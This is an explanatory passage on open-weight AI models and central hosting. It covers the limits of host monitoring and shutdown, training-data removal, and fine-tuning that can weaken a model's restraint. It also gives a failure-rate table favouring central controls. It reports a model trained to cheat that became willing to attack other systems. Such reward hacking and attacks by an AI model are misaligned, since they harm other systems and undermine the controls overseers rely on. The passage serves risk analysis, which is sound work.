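A host can't monitor or shut down a model that an operator runs from published weights. Nobody knows what share of the fleet's expected failures comes from such operators, but if it were 20%, even perfect controls at every host would not reduce that 20%.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards that come with them are the changes it made in training. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

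Anyone with the weights can also train the model further. A skilled attacker could restore the missing material, and an operator could weaken the model's restraint by accident. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to cheat became willing to attack other systems through training on 80 sets of flawed tasks. An operator that trains an open model on badly designed tasks might get the same result without noticing.

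Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5 with more training on respecting boundaries scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. The company had left some of this training out because employees found the model more usable without it, and it now considers that a mistake. A company that hosts its model can correct such a mistake by replacing the model for everyone, but if a developer has published the weights, each operator decides whether to switch to a better version.

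Software suppliers can still reach many operators who run downloaded models. If Ollama required a login by default, for example, it would protect its users even if the models' developers did nothing. The login could keep outsiders out, but it wouldn't stop an agent from misusing the access it already has.

### Central hosting and independent operators

A strong operator has good reasons to stay independent. Independence lets it run a model on a computer with no internet connection, keep its data from the host, and continue working when the host has an outage or has to withdraw a model. Researchers can also examine published weights without the developer's permission. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting how much the fleet depends on any single model, because monitoring can't remove the risk of a shared failure.

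Hosting helps weak operators much more than strong ones. Suppose hosting prevents 99% of an operator's own failures, but a fault at the host causes a failure at every customer once in 10,000 years. A weak operator's yearly failure rate would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,000, while a strong operator's would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

The table shows the expected number of failures a year in the two-group fleet, depending on who uses the host and how often the host has such a fault.

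| Who uses the host | Fault once in 10,000 years | Fault once in 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Everyone | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Only the 100 weak operators | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Only 90 of the weak operators | 0.22 | 0.21 |

All operators should use the host only if it has a fault less than about once in 100,000 years, and no host has a long enough record to demonstrate that. If faults are more frequent, moving the strong operators there cancels most of the benefit of moving the weak ones.

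This favours strict central controls by default, with exemptions for operators that can show strong containment of their own. Microsoft's treatment of customers with their own access rules is a partial example, although having such rules doesn't prove that they are good. The approach can tolerate some errors. In the last row, ten of the 100 weak operators wrongly receive an exemption, and the fleet still has only about a fifth as many expected failures as it has with no host.
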